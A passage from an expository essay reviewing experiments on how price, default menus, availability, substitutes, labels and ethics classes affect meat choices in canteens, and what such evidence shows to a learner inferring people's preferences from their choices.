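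| Price change | Vegetarian meals | Meat meals | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 59 | 100 |
| 2.5 francs off vegetarian | 45 | 62 | 107 |
| 2.5 francs on meat | 46 | 42 | 88 |
| 1.2 francs off and 1.2 on | 46 | 50 | 96 |

On these figures, the cafeterias sold about four or five more vegetarian meals under each of the three price changes. The main difference was in how many meat meals they sold. Under the surcharge, they sold 17 fewer meat meals but only 5 more vegetarian ones, so much of the rise in the vegetarian share may have come from people buying their meat elsewhere. If everyone who left bought meat elsewhere, the extra price for an even split would be nearly 5 francs rather than 2. The vegetarian share in the other eight cafeterias did fall by 8.6% during those weeks, though their menus varied from week to week.

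The counts are uncertain because only the surcharge had a clear effect on total sales. Salvi and colleagues' adjustment for who was buying addresses a different problem, which is that the vegetarian share could rise just because keen meat eaters stay away altogether. It can't correct for a person who eats in the usual cafeteria when she wants the curry and goes to another one when she wants chicken.

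The order of the phases may also matter. The discount always came first, when diners may not yet have got used to checking prices. By the time the surcharge began, they had seen prices change for two weeks. The menus also differed between phases, so the vegetarian dishes may have been more appealing in the surcharge weeks. Varying the order of the phases across cafeterias would have helped separate these effects from the effect of price.

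Finally, people can take a price change as a message. EPFL announced the experiment in advance through a newsletter and a web page. Lanz, Wurlod and colleagues (2017), in *The Behavioral Effect of Pigovian Regulation*, point out that penalties and rewards meant to encourage socially beneficial behaviour can affect people in ways other than by changing relative prices. A diner might take a surcharge on meat as a sign that the university disapproves of eating meat, and either go along with that view or resent it.

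The diners' liking for meat probably changed little between October and December. Yet a learner with data from only the surcharge weeks would infer that a couple of francs outweighs it, while one with data from only the discount weeks would infer that almost no amount of money does. Neither estimate is a stable value that the diners place on meat. A learner would also need data on what they usually paid, where else they could eat and what they had heard about the new prices to infer how much their choices reflect what they want to eat. More modestly, when meat cost 2.5 francs more, some people who would otherwise have bought it, perhaps one in twelve, chose a vegetarian meal instead, so their preference for meat at that lunch was not very strong.

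### Who responds to price

Salvi and colleagues found no evidence that customers' responses to the price changes depended on how often they had chosen vegetarian meals in the six weeks before the experiment. The groups they compared ranged from customers who had done so less than a quarter of the time to those who had done so more than three quarters of the time. People who nearly always eat meat might have been expected to ignore small price changes, especially if they choose it out of habit. Staff responded less than students. The surcharge raised the vegetarian share by 5.8 percentage points less among staff, and the combination by 12.2 points less. Salvi and colleagues attributed this difference to income.

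An earlier experiment at a Cambridge college suggests the opposite about habitual meat eaters. In *Price of change*, Garnett, Balmford and colleagues (2021) took 20p off vegetarian meals and added 20p to meat meals, widening the gap from 47p to 87p. Across 13,840 meals, the vegetarian share rose by 3.2 percentage points. But only the quarter of diners who had already eaten the most vegetarian food clearly responded, and their vegetarian share rose by 13.7 points.

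The size of the price change might explain the difference. Forty pence may sway someone who is nearly undecided but not someone who strongly prefers meat, whereas 2.5 francs is 15% to 40% of the price of an EPFL meal. Cambridge students also paid mostly by university card, so some may not have noticed the change. The Cambridge result comes from only 325 diners split into four groups, and failing to find a difference at EPFL does not show that there was none. Still, nothing in the EPFL data suggests that a long record of choosing meat makes people insensitive to price.

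At HEC Paris, a business school in the countryside with few other places to eat, diners had less opportunity to leave. Handziuk and Lovo (2024), in *Carbon information, pricing, and bans. Evidence from a field experiment*, linked each dish's price to its carbon footprint for four weeks, using the formula

$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} + (F - 3) \times v$$

where $F$ is the footprint in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent and $v$ is a charge of between €0.10 and €0.50 per kilogram. At the highest charge, a dish with a footprint of 7 kilograms cost €2 more than before, and one with a footprint of 1 kilogram cost €1 less. The average footprint of the meals people bought fell by about a quarter, and attendance did not change. This is a strong response to price, but some of it may have been a switch from beef to chicken, which lowers emissions without sparing any animals.

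Discounts can also steer people away from meat. *Informational Nudges or Incentives?* describes an experiment at a public festival in which vouchers for vegetarian food made people less likely to choose meat. A voucher may attract more attention than a lower price on a menu, or people may see an unused voucher as a loss, so the result is compatible with loss aversion. But it rules out the explanation that people respond only when meat gets more expensive.

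### What people think substitutes cost

Shoppers respond to the price they expect to pay. Someone who assumes that plant-based burgers are expensive may never look at the label. *Shifting Plates* (Couture, Hankins and colleagues, 2026) told 1,016 UK adults that beef had gone up by 9%, then asked how much the price of plant-based meat had risen over the past year. The average guess was 15.4%, nearly four times the actual rate, though the beef figure may have raised people's guesses.

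People who were more attached to meat were more likely to think that plant-based meat cost more than animal meat. Reluctance to try unfamiliar foods did not predict this belief. Attachment to meat may influence what people believe about prices, perhaps because "it's too expensive" is a comfortable reason not to try the alternative. Another possibility is that people who love meat spend less time looking at substitutes.

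*The Price is Not Right* favours an explanation of the second kind. In two studies, participants guessed the prices of products pictured in online supermarkets. They systematically overestimated the prices of plant-based products, and seeing a list of reference prices reduced the error. The researchers had expected the error because people know these products less well and because a few expensive ones may distort their impression of the rest. If unfamiliarity fully explains the error, real prices should correct the beliefs of people attached to meat as easily as anyone else's.

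Mistakes like these can mislead a preference learner. Suppose a beef burger and a plant-based one cost the same, but a shopper thinks the plant-based one costs a euro more. If each extra euro lowers a product's utility by 0.47, as it did on average in the Dutch choice experiment, his mistake gives beef an advantage of 0.47. A learner that has only the true prices will count this as a preference for beef, nearly as large as the average preference for meat over substitutes in that experiment. Asking him what he thought the burgers cost would give the learner the prices he had in mind, but it would not show whether he had made an innocent mistake or believed the plant-based burger was expensive because he didn't want to buy it.

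## Testing convenience and availability

Even if the lentil curry cost the same as the chicken and tasted as good, the woman in the canteen might still eat chicken because it is easier to get. The curry might take more effort to prepare or to find, the canteen might seldom offer it, or the staff might serve chicken to anyone who doesn't ask for something else. In experiments, changing the default dish can reverse what most people choose, while adding a plant-based substitute to a menu often makes little difference to how much meat people order.

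### Effort to prepare and effort to find

Experiments in canteens and restaurants can't test how the effort of preparing food affects what people eat, since diners don't do the cooking. Researchers could instead give some households a lentil curry that needs only reheating and others the ingredients for the same curry. Appleton's survey linked convenience to eating more meat, but the causation may also run the other way, because people who cook meat every week become quick at it.

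Researchers can more easily isolate the effort of finding a dish, because they can move the dish without changing anything else about it. The review *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices* describes a study in which vegetarian dishes sold slightly better after staff put the vegetarian option on the counter where customers ordered.

Making meat harder to find seems to have a larger effect. In an experiment described in Faunalytics' *Promoting Meat-Free Meals Through Default Menus*, some students received a menu of five meat-free meals and were told that a second menu, on a wall about 3.5 metres away, had other options. Other students received a single menu with both kinds of meal. The meat-free menu multiplied the odds of choosing a meal without meat by 4.1, according to *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*. Walking 3.5 metres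 takes little effort, so much of this effect probably came from making the meat-free meals the default. The choices were also hypothetical. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the students neither paid for nor received the meals they chose.

### Vegetarian defaults

*Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices* (Hansen, Schilling and Malthesen, 2019) tested defaults at three conferences in Copenhagen. One registration form listed a non-vegetarian lunch buffet and had a blank line for anyone who wanted a vegetarian dish. The other listed a vegetarian buffet and had a blank line for anyone who wanted a non-vegetarian dish. Each person received one of the two forms at random.

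| Conference | Replies | Vegetarian choice, meat default | Vegetarian choice, vegetarian default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health services | 108 | 2% | 87% |
| Consumer behaviour | 112 | 6% | 86% |
| Association of graduates | 110 | 12.5% | 89% |
| All three | 330 | 6% | 87% |

About 6% of people wanted a vegetarian lunch enough to ask for one, and about 13% wanted meat enough to ask. If nobody asked for a dish just to go against the form, the remaining 81% would have accepted either buffet. A preference learner that didn't account for the forms would badly misjudge these people's preferences. It would infer a preference for meat of 2.75 in log-odds from the first form alone, and a preference for vegetarian food of 1.90 from the second.

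The participants were mostly highly educated people choosing a single lunch, and Hansen and colleagues recorded what they requested, not what they ate. At the third conference, 40 people answered the first form and 70 the second, a bigger imbalance than random assignment with equal odds would normally produce. But no likely difference between the groups could explain such a wide gap.

Defaults also seem to work where people eat regularly. Ardesch and colleagues studied a faculty cafeteria at Radboud University in the Netherlands that removed meat from its display case and listed it on screens above the counter, so customers had to ask for it. Meat and vegetarian items cost about the same. Meat made up 49% of lunchtime items sold before the change, 11% just after it and 6% ten weeks later. The default probably caused only part of this fall, because the cafeteria also offered fewer meat items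 and more vegetarian ones, and the study had no comparison cafeteria. *Nudging à la carte* (Gravert and Kurz, 2019) also reports a large effect in a restaurant where one version of the menu listed vegetarian and fish dishes and offered meat only on request.

### Smaller default portions

A default can also set how much meat a person gets. At a German rehabilitation clinic, canteen staff served a smaller portion of meat and gave more only to customers who asked. This cut meat consumption by 33%, according to the University of Bonn's *Less meat consumption in canteens*.

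Lemken (2024), in *Forced Active Choice or Default Nudging?*, compares this default with requiring every customer to say how much meat they want. Asking customers also reduced meat consumption, which suggests that the usual portion gave some of them more than they would have chosen. However, people may ask for less meat than they want when they have to tell health clinic staff how much to serve.

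*Effect of a portion-size default nudge on meat consumption and diner satisfaction* (Voşki, Braginsky and colleagues, 2025) reports less clear results from Stanford University, where dining hall staff were given smaller spoons for serving meat and told to add a second scoop only if a diner asked. At a burrito bar, the amount of meat served per day was 18% lower when staff used a 3-ounce spoon instead of the usual 4-ounce one, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). At a second dining hall, a 2-ounce spoon did not reduce the amount of meat served, and it made diners less satisfied.

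By rough arithmetic, diners must have responded very differently to the two smaller spoons. If everyone had been taking one full 4-ounce scoop, the 18% fall with the 3-ounce spoon means that about one diner in eleven took a second scoop. On the same assumption, the 2-ounce spoon would have made no difference only if diners took two scoops each on average.

Voşki and colleagues suggest that people accept a smaller portion if it still looks normal but make up for one that looks too small. In earlier experiments they cite, Dutch restaurants and company canteens served smaller portions and cut meat consumption by 12% to 34% while keeping diners satisfied. The two Stanford halls served different dishes to different students, though, so spoon size may not be the whole explanation.

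### Changing the balance of a menu

A canteen can change how many of its dishes contain meat instead of changing what people get automatically. In a 2019 study of three Cambridge college cafeterias by Garnett and colleagues, doubling the share of vegetarian dishes from 25% to 50% was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in vegetarian sales, according to *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices*.

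The rise would have been 25 points if diners had picked dishes at random, and zero if every diner had already settled on either meat or vegetarian food. The actual rise was about a third of 25 points, as we would expect if some diners choose between particular dishes and don't much mind whether the one they like best contains meat.

*The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales* (Becker, Garnett and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller change in six English workplace cafeterias. Managers replaced one meat or fish dish a day with a vegetarian one, starting in a randomly assigned week. Across 26,170 meals, the odds of a customer choosing a vegetarian meal rose by 41%. In a cafeteria where a quarter of the meals sold were vegetarian, this would raise the share to about 32%. The odds rose by 63% when Becker and colleagues counted only the days on which managers had followed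 the instructions. *Impact of increasing the relative availability of meat-free options on food selection* describes another experiment, in which meat's share of hot meals fell by about 20 percentage points in a cafeteria that offered relatively more meat-free dishes and did not clearly change in the comparison cafeterias.

Becker and colleagues suggest three ways a swap like this could work. Customers' favourite dish of the day is more likely to be vegetarian, they may infer that other people there eat vegetarian food, and a vegetarian dish is more likely to be in a prominent position. Only the first depends on how much customers like the food.

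Menus can also change greatly outside experiments. AlphaGalileo's *Menus in German university canteens change fundamentally* describes a study, led by the University of Konstanz, of about 3.7 million menu entries from 340 canteens. Between 2015 and 2024, vegan dishes rose from 10.7% to 39.7% of the main dishes on offer. Most of the added vegan dishes replaced vegetarian dishes, which fell from 43.6% to 25.4%, while meat dishes fell from 39.9% to 30.3%. The relative price difference between plant-based and meat dishes hardly changed.

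These figures cover what canteens offered, not what students ate. If students now eat more vegan lunches than in 2015, they may want them more, or the menu may have changed while their tastes stayed the same. An observer would need to see both the menus and the purchases to know which.

### Adding a substitute

In the Cambridge and English workplace studies, vegetarian dishes replaced meat dishes. Adding a substitute while keeping all the meat has a much smaller effect. Hope, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a bite out of meat*, asked 4,431 US adults to choose a taco filling from a copy of the restaurant chain Chipotle's online menu. All of them could choose meat or vegetables. Some could also choose Sofritas, a shredded tofu that Chipotle sells, and others could also choose Sofritas or "Chick'nitas", an invented chicken substitute at the same price as the chicken.

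Adding Sofritas reduced meat orders by 1.1 percentage points, and adding both substitutes reduced them by 2.1. Neither fall was statistically significant. For both substitutes together, the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 0.1.

About 6% of people chose a substitute when both were on the menu. The substitutes disproportionately attracted people who would otherwise have ordered vegetables. Chicken orders fell from 40.8% to 35.6%, but orders for other meats rose and offset more than half of that drop. Total meat orders would have fallen by about 5 percentage points if the substitutes had drawn customers from all the existing options in proportion to their popularity, as the choice formula that preference learners commonly use implies.

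Nobody in this experiment paid for or tasted a taco, but Peacock (2026), in *Was I too optimistic about plant-based meat?*, reports a study of real sales led by Jared Winslow. It covered 1.2 million transactions from restaurants in the US and Canada between 2016 and 2023. Across six restaurants, adding a plant-based meat to the menu was associated with an average fall of 1% in meat purchases, but the uncertainty ranged from a 15% fall to a 16% rise. In the three restaurants with the most precise estimates, any effect was within about 5% in either direction. The substitutes made up between 1% and 9% of purchases, even though they cost $1 to $2.50 more than the matching meat dishes.

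These results are consistent with the large effects of defaults. When a canteen adds a substitute, the woman can still choose chicken, so she will switch only if she likes the substitute better. If the canteen takes the chicken away, she has to choose something else, even if she likes everything else less. If it changes the default, she may eat something different without comparing the dishes. The small effect of adding substitutes is some evidence against the price, taste and convenience hypothesis, though the restaurants charged more for the substitutes and the taco customers had to guess what Chick'nitas tasted like.

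Adding an option can reduce meat eating if it is close to what people already buy. Voşki and colleagues cite a month-long experiment in which a Belgian food shop sold 100- and 125-gram sausages alongside the regular 150-gram ones. Customers bought more of the smaller sausages, and the total amount of meat sold fell.

The table converts several of these results into log-odds.

| Change | Increase in log-odds of a meat-free choice |
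|---|---|
| Vegetarian instead of meat default at conferences | 4.65 |
| Meat moved from display case to screens, after ten weeks | 2.74 |
| Meat on a second menu 3.5 metres away | 1.41 |
| Larger share of meat-free dishes in one cafeteria | 0.81 |
| One meat dish a day replaced in workplace cafeterias | 0.34 |
| Two substitutes added to a taco menu | 0.23 |

By comparison, the 2.5-franc surcharge on meat at the Swiss university produced an increase of 0.44, less than a tenth of the conference default's effect. The settings differ too much to rank the effects exactly, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large on their own.

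### What a large default effect shows

People might keep a default for at least four reasons, and only the first means that their preferences are weak. They may not mind much what they eat, or they may not have noticed that they had a choice. They may take the default as a hint about what the organisers recommend or what everyone else will have. Or they may want something else but not want to make a fuss.

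Opt-out rates give some idea of how strong preferences are. A person who notices the choice will ask for the other dish if

$$U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{default}} > c$$

where $c$ is what asking costs her in effort and embarrassment. If she asks, we learn that her preference is stronger than $c$. If she doesn't, we learn only that it is weaker, or that she didn't notice.

Hansen and colleagues recorded gender at two of the conferences. When the default was meat, 10% of women and 7% of men asked for a vegetarian dish. When the default was vegetarian, 5% of women and 37% of men asked for meat. The men probably read the form about as carefully as the women, so more of them must have wanted meat enough to ask, or felt they ought to have it. Testing only the meat default would have missed this difference. But only 30 men received the vegetarian form, so the 37% is imprecise.

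Researchers could test how much the hassle of opting out matters by reducing it. The conference form asked people whether they wanted a dish "prepared for you", which may have made requesting meat feel like asking for a favour. If far more people chose meat when they only had to tick a box, many of the original 81% who hadn't asked for it had wanted it.

Having staff ask everyone goes further, since nobody can overlook the question or feel awkward about raising it. *Will customers accept a little in their cafeteria meals?* (2024), a notice from the German science news service idw, reports that in the clinic experiment, the difference between men and women in accepting a smaller portion was larger when staff asked them than when the smaller portion was the default. The default therefore seems to have kept some people from taking the portion they would otherwise have chosen.

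Repeat visits help to test whether a vegetarian default works because diners overlook it. Someone who overlooks it once will notice when her lunch arrives, and if she wants meat, she should be asking for it by the second week. At the Radboud cafeteria, meat sales kept falling over ten weeks, so inattention is unlikely to be the main explanation there. Some meat eaters may have stopped coming, though total sales were higher than before the change. Surveys in the cafeteria found no increase in anger or in the feeling that the cafeteria was restricting people's freedom, but the respondents had not necessarily bought lunch there.

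A recommendation alone doesn't seem to be enough to change what people eat. *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices* cites a randomised experiment in restaurants in four European countries, where labelling a plant-based option "dish of the day" had no effect on people's choices. A default might be a stronger hint, because it also suggests what other people will be eating. The hint may matter most to people who want someone else to decide. Resource's *What if the vegetarian option is the default option on the menu?* (2024) reports that guests in a Utrecht restaurant who ordered a surprise menu from the chef were more likely to have the vegetarian version when it was the default.

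Defaults help people follow through on plans to eat less meat, but they also affect people who have no such plans. Ardesch and colleagues cite an experiment in which a vegetarian default had a stronger effect on people who did not intend to cut down than on those who did. People who wanted to cut down may already have been choosing vegetarian dishes, so the default would have changed fewer of their choices.

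When a canteen stops serving meat, diners who want it have to eat elsewhere. Heavy meat eaters visited the Bonn canteens less often during the vegetarian month. But Merk et al. (2024) studied meat-free days in German canteens and found no significant fall in total on-site sales, although staff and guests were more likely than students to switch to alternatives. Many diners, then, did not want meat enough to go elsewhere for lunch.

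At the third Copenhagen conference, Hansen and colleagues told people about the experiment and asked their opinion of it. Of those who received the vegetarian default, 87% approved of making the buffet vegetarian by default. Some may have been polite to the researchers, but people who had badly wanted meat would probably have been less approving. So most of them probably had only a weak preference about that one lunch, though they might have objected to a vegetarian default every day.

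## Testing whether moral concern changes what people eat

Experiments on habit, price and defaults don't show whether people's concern for farm animals affects what they eat. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen that concern or remind people of it, then see what they buy. Most studies that try something like this find small effects or none. The clearest exceptions are studies of university classes on the ethics of eating meat, after which students bought less meat for at least several weeks.

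### Why surveys cannot settle the question

Moral concern may lower everyone's meat intake yet correlate only weakly with it, because nearly everyone shares that concern. A strong correlation can mislead too, because eating meat may change how people think about animals. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment that randomly assigned people to eat either beef or nuts. Those who ate the beef then rated cows as less capable of suffering and showed less moral concern.

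Experiments avoid both problems, but when they find no effect, the reason can be unclear. If researchers hand out leaflets about chicken farms and chicken sales stay the same, people's concern for chickens may not affect what they buy, or the leaflets may not have made anyone more concerned. To tell which, researchers need to measure both concern and purchases, and few have done so.

For a long time, very few studies measured what people bought. *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, a 2018 systematic review, found two studies of written information about animal welfare, and both measured only how much meat people intended to eat. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a study of animal-advocacy pamphlets, later counted only three earlier randomised field trials of ways to reduce meat eating that measured actual consumption. One was the Copenhagen conference experiment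 on defaults.

### Leaflets, videos and other appeals

Mathur and colleagues combined 100 estimates of how well appeals on behalf of animals work, covering 24,817 people. The appeals included leaflets about factory farms, mock newspaper articles and photographs of meat next to the animal it came from. On average, they made people 22% more likely to have low meat consumption. If half of the people who saw no appeal had low meat consumption, about 61% of those who saw one would.

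However, 57% of the estimates measured what people intended to eat, and another 41% measured what they said they had eaten. Only two came from observing what people did. In about half of the studies, participants also answered the questions immediately after the appeal. People who have just seen pictures of a factory farm can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

Mathur and colleagues calculated that this bias could explain the whole result if the appeals made people 22% more likely to report low consumption without changing what they ate. This seems possible, since 68% of the estimates came from studies at high risk of such bias. Among studies that had registered their plans in advance and published their data, the average increase in the likelihood of low consumption was only 9%.

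Maya Mathur later worked on a stricter review, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025). It included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began, with at least 25 people in each group or at least ten groups of people in total. It also covered appeals about health and the environment, and some other methods. Thirty-five papers met the criteria, with 112 interventions and about 87,000 participants.

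Green and colleagues reported effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups by how much people in the control group vary. The average effect was 0.07 for all interventions, 0.03 for appeals to animal welfare, 0.08 for appeals to health and 0.09 for appeals to the environment. Among the Australians whom Northrope and colleagues surveyed, an effect of 0.03 would mean eating red meat on one fewer day about every five months.

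On the same scale, the 22% increase in the earlier review corresponds to roughly 0.25, about eight times as much. The difference is probably due mainly to the quality of the studies. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed their criteria, the average for all interventions rose from 0.07 to 0.20. When they instead corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

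Averages like these can hide appeals that work. Green and colleagues estimate that 8% of the true effects are above 0.2, and they think a few of the more successful interventions are worth repeating. After two outside evaluations of the review, David Reinstein's *Can we do useful meta-analysis?* (2025) called it ambitious and useful but noted important limitations. Still, the review's criteria make it a better guide than the earlier review to whether a typical leaflet or video changes what people eat.

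The average effect of a leaflet is a better guide to whether leaflets change what people eat than to whether moral concern does. Most Europeans already say that farm animals deserve better protection, so a leaflet may add little to what they believe. In that case, an average effect near zero would show that leaflets have little influence on diet, without showing the same of moral concern.

### Labels in German canteens

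The University of Hamburg's *Labels Do Not Lead to More Sustainable Consumption in University Cafeterias* (2026) reports that climate, health and animal-welfare labels did not make consumption more sustainable in three university canteens, although labels at the counter might be expected to work better than leaflets because people see them when they choose. Researchers from Hamburg and Kiel analysed more than 1.7 million meal purchases over three years, allowing for prices, the popularity of each dish, the other dishes on offer and the general trend towards vegetarian food.

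There was no evidence that diners chose labelled dishes more often. The dishes' share of sales either did not change significantly or, in some cases, fell.

Other studies by the same researchers suggest a reason. People spontaneously associated labelled dishes with better taste, but they also expected dishes with health or animal-welfare labels to cost more. A student who cares about chickens might therefore skip the labelled dish to save money, even if it cost no more than the others.

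People can also fail to act on their concern because they think meat-free food lacks something they need. Macdonald (2025), in *Reducing meat consumption with consumer insights and the nudge by proxy*, surveyed 1,500 UK students and found that protein was the biggest perceived barrier to a meat-free diet. In a choice experiment, a label showing the protein content of a meat-free option led more people to choose it than a carbon label did. For some of these people, the obstacle may have been a belief about nutrition rather than a lack of concern.

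### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence that moral arguments can change what people buy comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), an experiment that three philosophers ran at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after studying the ethics of eating it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemn meat eating more often than other professors but report eating about as much meat.

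The experiment involved 1,332 students in four philosophy courses in 2017. About half read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong, discussed it for 50 minutes and could choose to watch a video with footage of factory farms. The others did the same for an article about giving to charity.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained dining card records for 495 students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most drinks and small snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

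Students did not seem to gradually return to their old choices over the following weeks, though the data were too limited to rule this out. The drop in meat purchases apparently came from many students cutting down a little, rather than from a few becoming vegetarian. Among the 133 students with enough later purchases to judge, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the class either.

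The class probably did not work only by changing students' minds about whether eating meat is wrong. It raised agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical by 14 percentage points and lowered meat's share of purchases by 7 points. If only the students who newly agreed had bought less meat, meat's share of their purchases would have had to fall by about 50 points (7 ÷ 0.14), from 52% to almost nothing, and far too few students were vegetarian for that to have happened. Some students may have moved towards agreement without reaching it, but opinions were only weakly related to purchases, with a correlation of −0.13.

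Other students may have already thought eating meat was wrong and started to act on that belief. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that such a student might have made a specific plan, such as choosing the vegetarian dish at lunch the next day. Students may also have found ham less appealing without thinking about the arguments again.

Social influence is another possibility. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. In a later study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. According to Faunalytics, 39% took the pledge, but the share ranged from 0% to 81% across discussion groups. Differences this large suggest that students responded to the people in the room as well as to the arguments.

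Students in the experiment did not choose their topic, but the researchers could not fully randomise who studied what. The records don't cover what students ate off campus. Many purchases without meat were snacks or drinks, so some students may have replaced a burger with crisps instead of a vegetarian meal.

A second test, using $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, found no effect. In each group, 10% of the students who used the voucher bought something vegetarian. This is weak evidence against the main result, because only 373 students used their vouchers. An effect on the odds of buying meat as large as the one in the dining card data would have raised the vegetarian share from 10% to only about 12.5%, too small a difference to detect with so few people.

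In the later study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 730 students read and discussed the same article. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%. This supports the original finding only weakly, because the purchase data covered just 113 students and there was no comparison group that didn't study the ethics of meat. Both studies also took place in southern California, where students may be unusually open to eating less meat.

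### Concern that people hold but don't think about

People may care about something and still not think about it when they choose lunch. The best test of this explanation is about climate change rather than animals. Schulze-Tilling (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Carbon Labels*, asked 444 people in Bonn how much they would pay to swap a cheese sandwich for each of four canteen meals. One of each person's decisions determined what they got for lunch and what they paid.

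Participants then guessed the carbon emissions of ten meals, without learning the right answers, and many of them priced the same four meals again. Guessing alone lowered the amount they would pay for high-emission meals by 8 to 10 cents. Among people who also saw carbon labels on the meals, the amount fell by about another 10 cents.

On average, people who had overestimated a meal's emissions offered less for it after seeing the label. If labels worked only by correcting mistakes, they should have offered more. Schulze-Tilling concludes that labels work mainly by directing attention to emissions. Participants may also have guessed what the researcher cared about from the ten questions about emissions, although anyone who changed their answers just to please her risked getting a lunch they didn't want.

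Schulze-Tilling describes the choice with a simple model in which the utility of a meal is

$$u = v - p - \theta\gamma e$$

Here $v$ is how much the person wants the meal apart from its emissions, $p$ is its price, and $e$ is the person's estimate of its emissions in kilograms. The person's guilt per kilogram is $\gamma$, and $\theta$ is how much attention they pay to emissions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

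The same model could describe concern for chickens. Suppose the woman in the canteen would pay €3 to avoid harming a chicken if she gave it her full attention, but her attention at the counter is only 0.1. Her concern then counts for 30 cents. A colleague who always thinks about chickens but would pay only 30 cents to spare one will make the same choices. A reminder that raised the woman's attention to 0.5 would distinguish the two, because her concern would then count for €1.50 while the colleague's would stay at 30 cents.

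Schulze-Tilling also put carbon labels on the dishes in one of Bonn's student canteens for seven weeks. Guests there became 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to choose meat, compared with guests at the other canteens. The effect lasted for at least three weeks after the labels came down, which is hard to explain if the labels worked only by drawing guests' attention. Guests may have remembered which dishes had high emissions, or discovered vegetarian dishes they liked.

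The closest test with animals is *Seeing Animals, Choosing Plants* by Murray, Meleady and Hodson. In spring 2025, a British university cafeteria put pictures of living animals on its menus beside the meat dishes, such as a pig next to the pork gyros. Diners presumably already knew that pork comes from pigs, so the pictures were mostly a reminder. The vegetarian share of meals rose from 15.2% to 17.9%.

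This increase is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the pictures may not have caused it. The study compared two six-day periods in a single cafeteria, and the matched menus fell on different days of the week. The cafeteria was also busier while the pictures were up, selling 1,603 meat meals compared with 1,459 before, so some of the change could be due to a different mix of customers.

If the pictures did work, moral concern may not have been the reason. In earlier experiments that Murray and colleagues cite, seeing the animal alongside the meat increased both empathy for the animal and disgust at the meat. A diner who finds the pork unappetising after seeing a pig may not have thought about whether eating it is wrong.

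There is also reason to doubt that the findings about carbon apply to animals. In a survey of 234 canteen guests in Bonn, 73% wanted to keep carbon labels permanently and 9% were against. But Mathur and colleagues cite research in which people deliberately avoided information about farm animals and admitted to doing so. People who are trying not to think about chickens might avoid a reminder that others, who have simply forgotten about them, might welcome.

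Deliberately avoiding information is an ambiguous sign of what people value. It suggests that they care enough to find the subject upsetting, since reading about something they didn't care about wouldn't bother them. But it may also mean that they would rather keep eating meat than find out whether they should stop.

### Comparison with price and defaults

Schulze-Tilling provides the fairest comparison between a reminder and a price change, having estimated the effects of both in the same Bonn canteens. A 10-cent increase in the price of meat relative to the vegetarian dish was associated with a fall of about 2 percentage points in the chance of choosing meat. By that estimate, the carbon labels had about the same effect as making meat 10 to 15 cents more expensive, or roughly 4% to 7% of its average price. However, Schulze-Tilling did not set the prices, so the price estimate relies on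 ordinary variation in which dishes were served together.

Several other studies also measured the share of purchases without meat, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Change | Increase in log-odds of a meat-free purchase | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics class | 0.27 | Purchases included snacks |
| Animal pictures on menus | 0.20 | No comparison cafeteria |
| Carbon labels in Bonn | About 0.1 | Concerned climate, not animals |
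| Meat 10 cents dearer in Bonn | 0.08 | Prices not set by experiment |
| Meat 2.5 francs dearer in Lausanne | 0.44 | Some diners ate elsewhere |
| One meat dish a day replaced in English workplaces | 0.34 | Some managers did not follow the plan |
| Meat moved out of the display case at Radboud | 2.74 | No comparison cafeteria |

The ethics class and the pictures had smaller effects than the Swiss surcharge, but the difference is small given how uncertain the estimates are. Moving meat out of sight had a far larger effect than any of the appeals to moral concern.

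The two reviews of appeals don't belong in this table because they combine results measured in grams, days per week and people's own reports of whether they cut down. The stricter review also doesn't show how appeals compare with defaults or prices, because it left out studies that measured only the immediate meal, including most experiments on defaults, and no study of meat prices met its criteria. It found an average effect of 0.21 for changes to how canteens and restaurants present food, but from only three estimates.

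The table also doesn't show how long each effect lasts. The vegetarian default in Copenhagen changed what about 81% of people requested for one lunch. The ethics class lowered meat's share of larger purchases by only 7 percentage points, but students kept buying less meat for weeks with no change to the menu. If the class had the same effect at every lunch, it would prevent as many meat meals per person in about twelve lunches as the default did in one.

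## Deciding which drivers express a value

In experiments, a vegetarian default can change what four in five people have for lunch without changing anyone's mind about animals. Such experiments show what causes people to eat meat, but not whether their choices express their values. Economists and philosophers disagree about that. Some think every choice reveals a preference, whatever led to it. Others would ignore choices people make under distorting conditions. A third group thinks even an unthinking act can show what someone cares about.

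### Taking every choice at face value

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy at given prices, without any theory of what goes on in their minds. On this approach, saying that a diner prefers the chicken means only that she takes it when she could have had the curry. It makes no difference whether she took it for its flavour, out of habit or because it was at the front of the counter.

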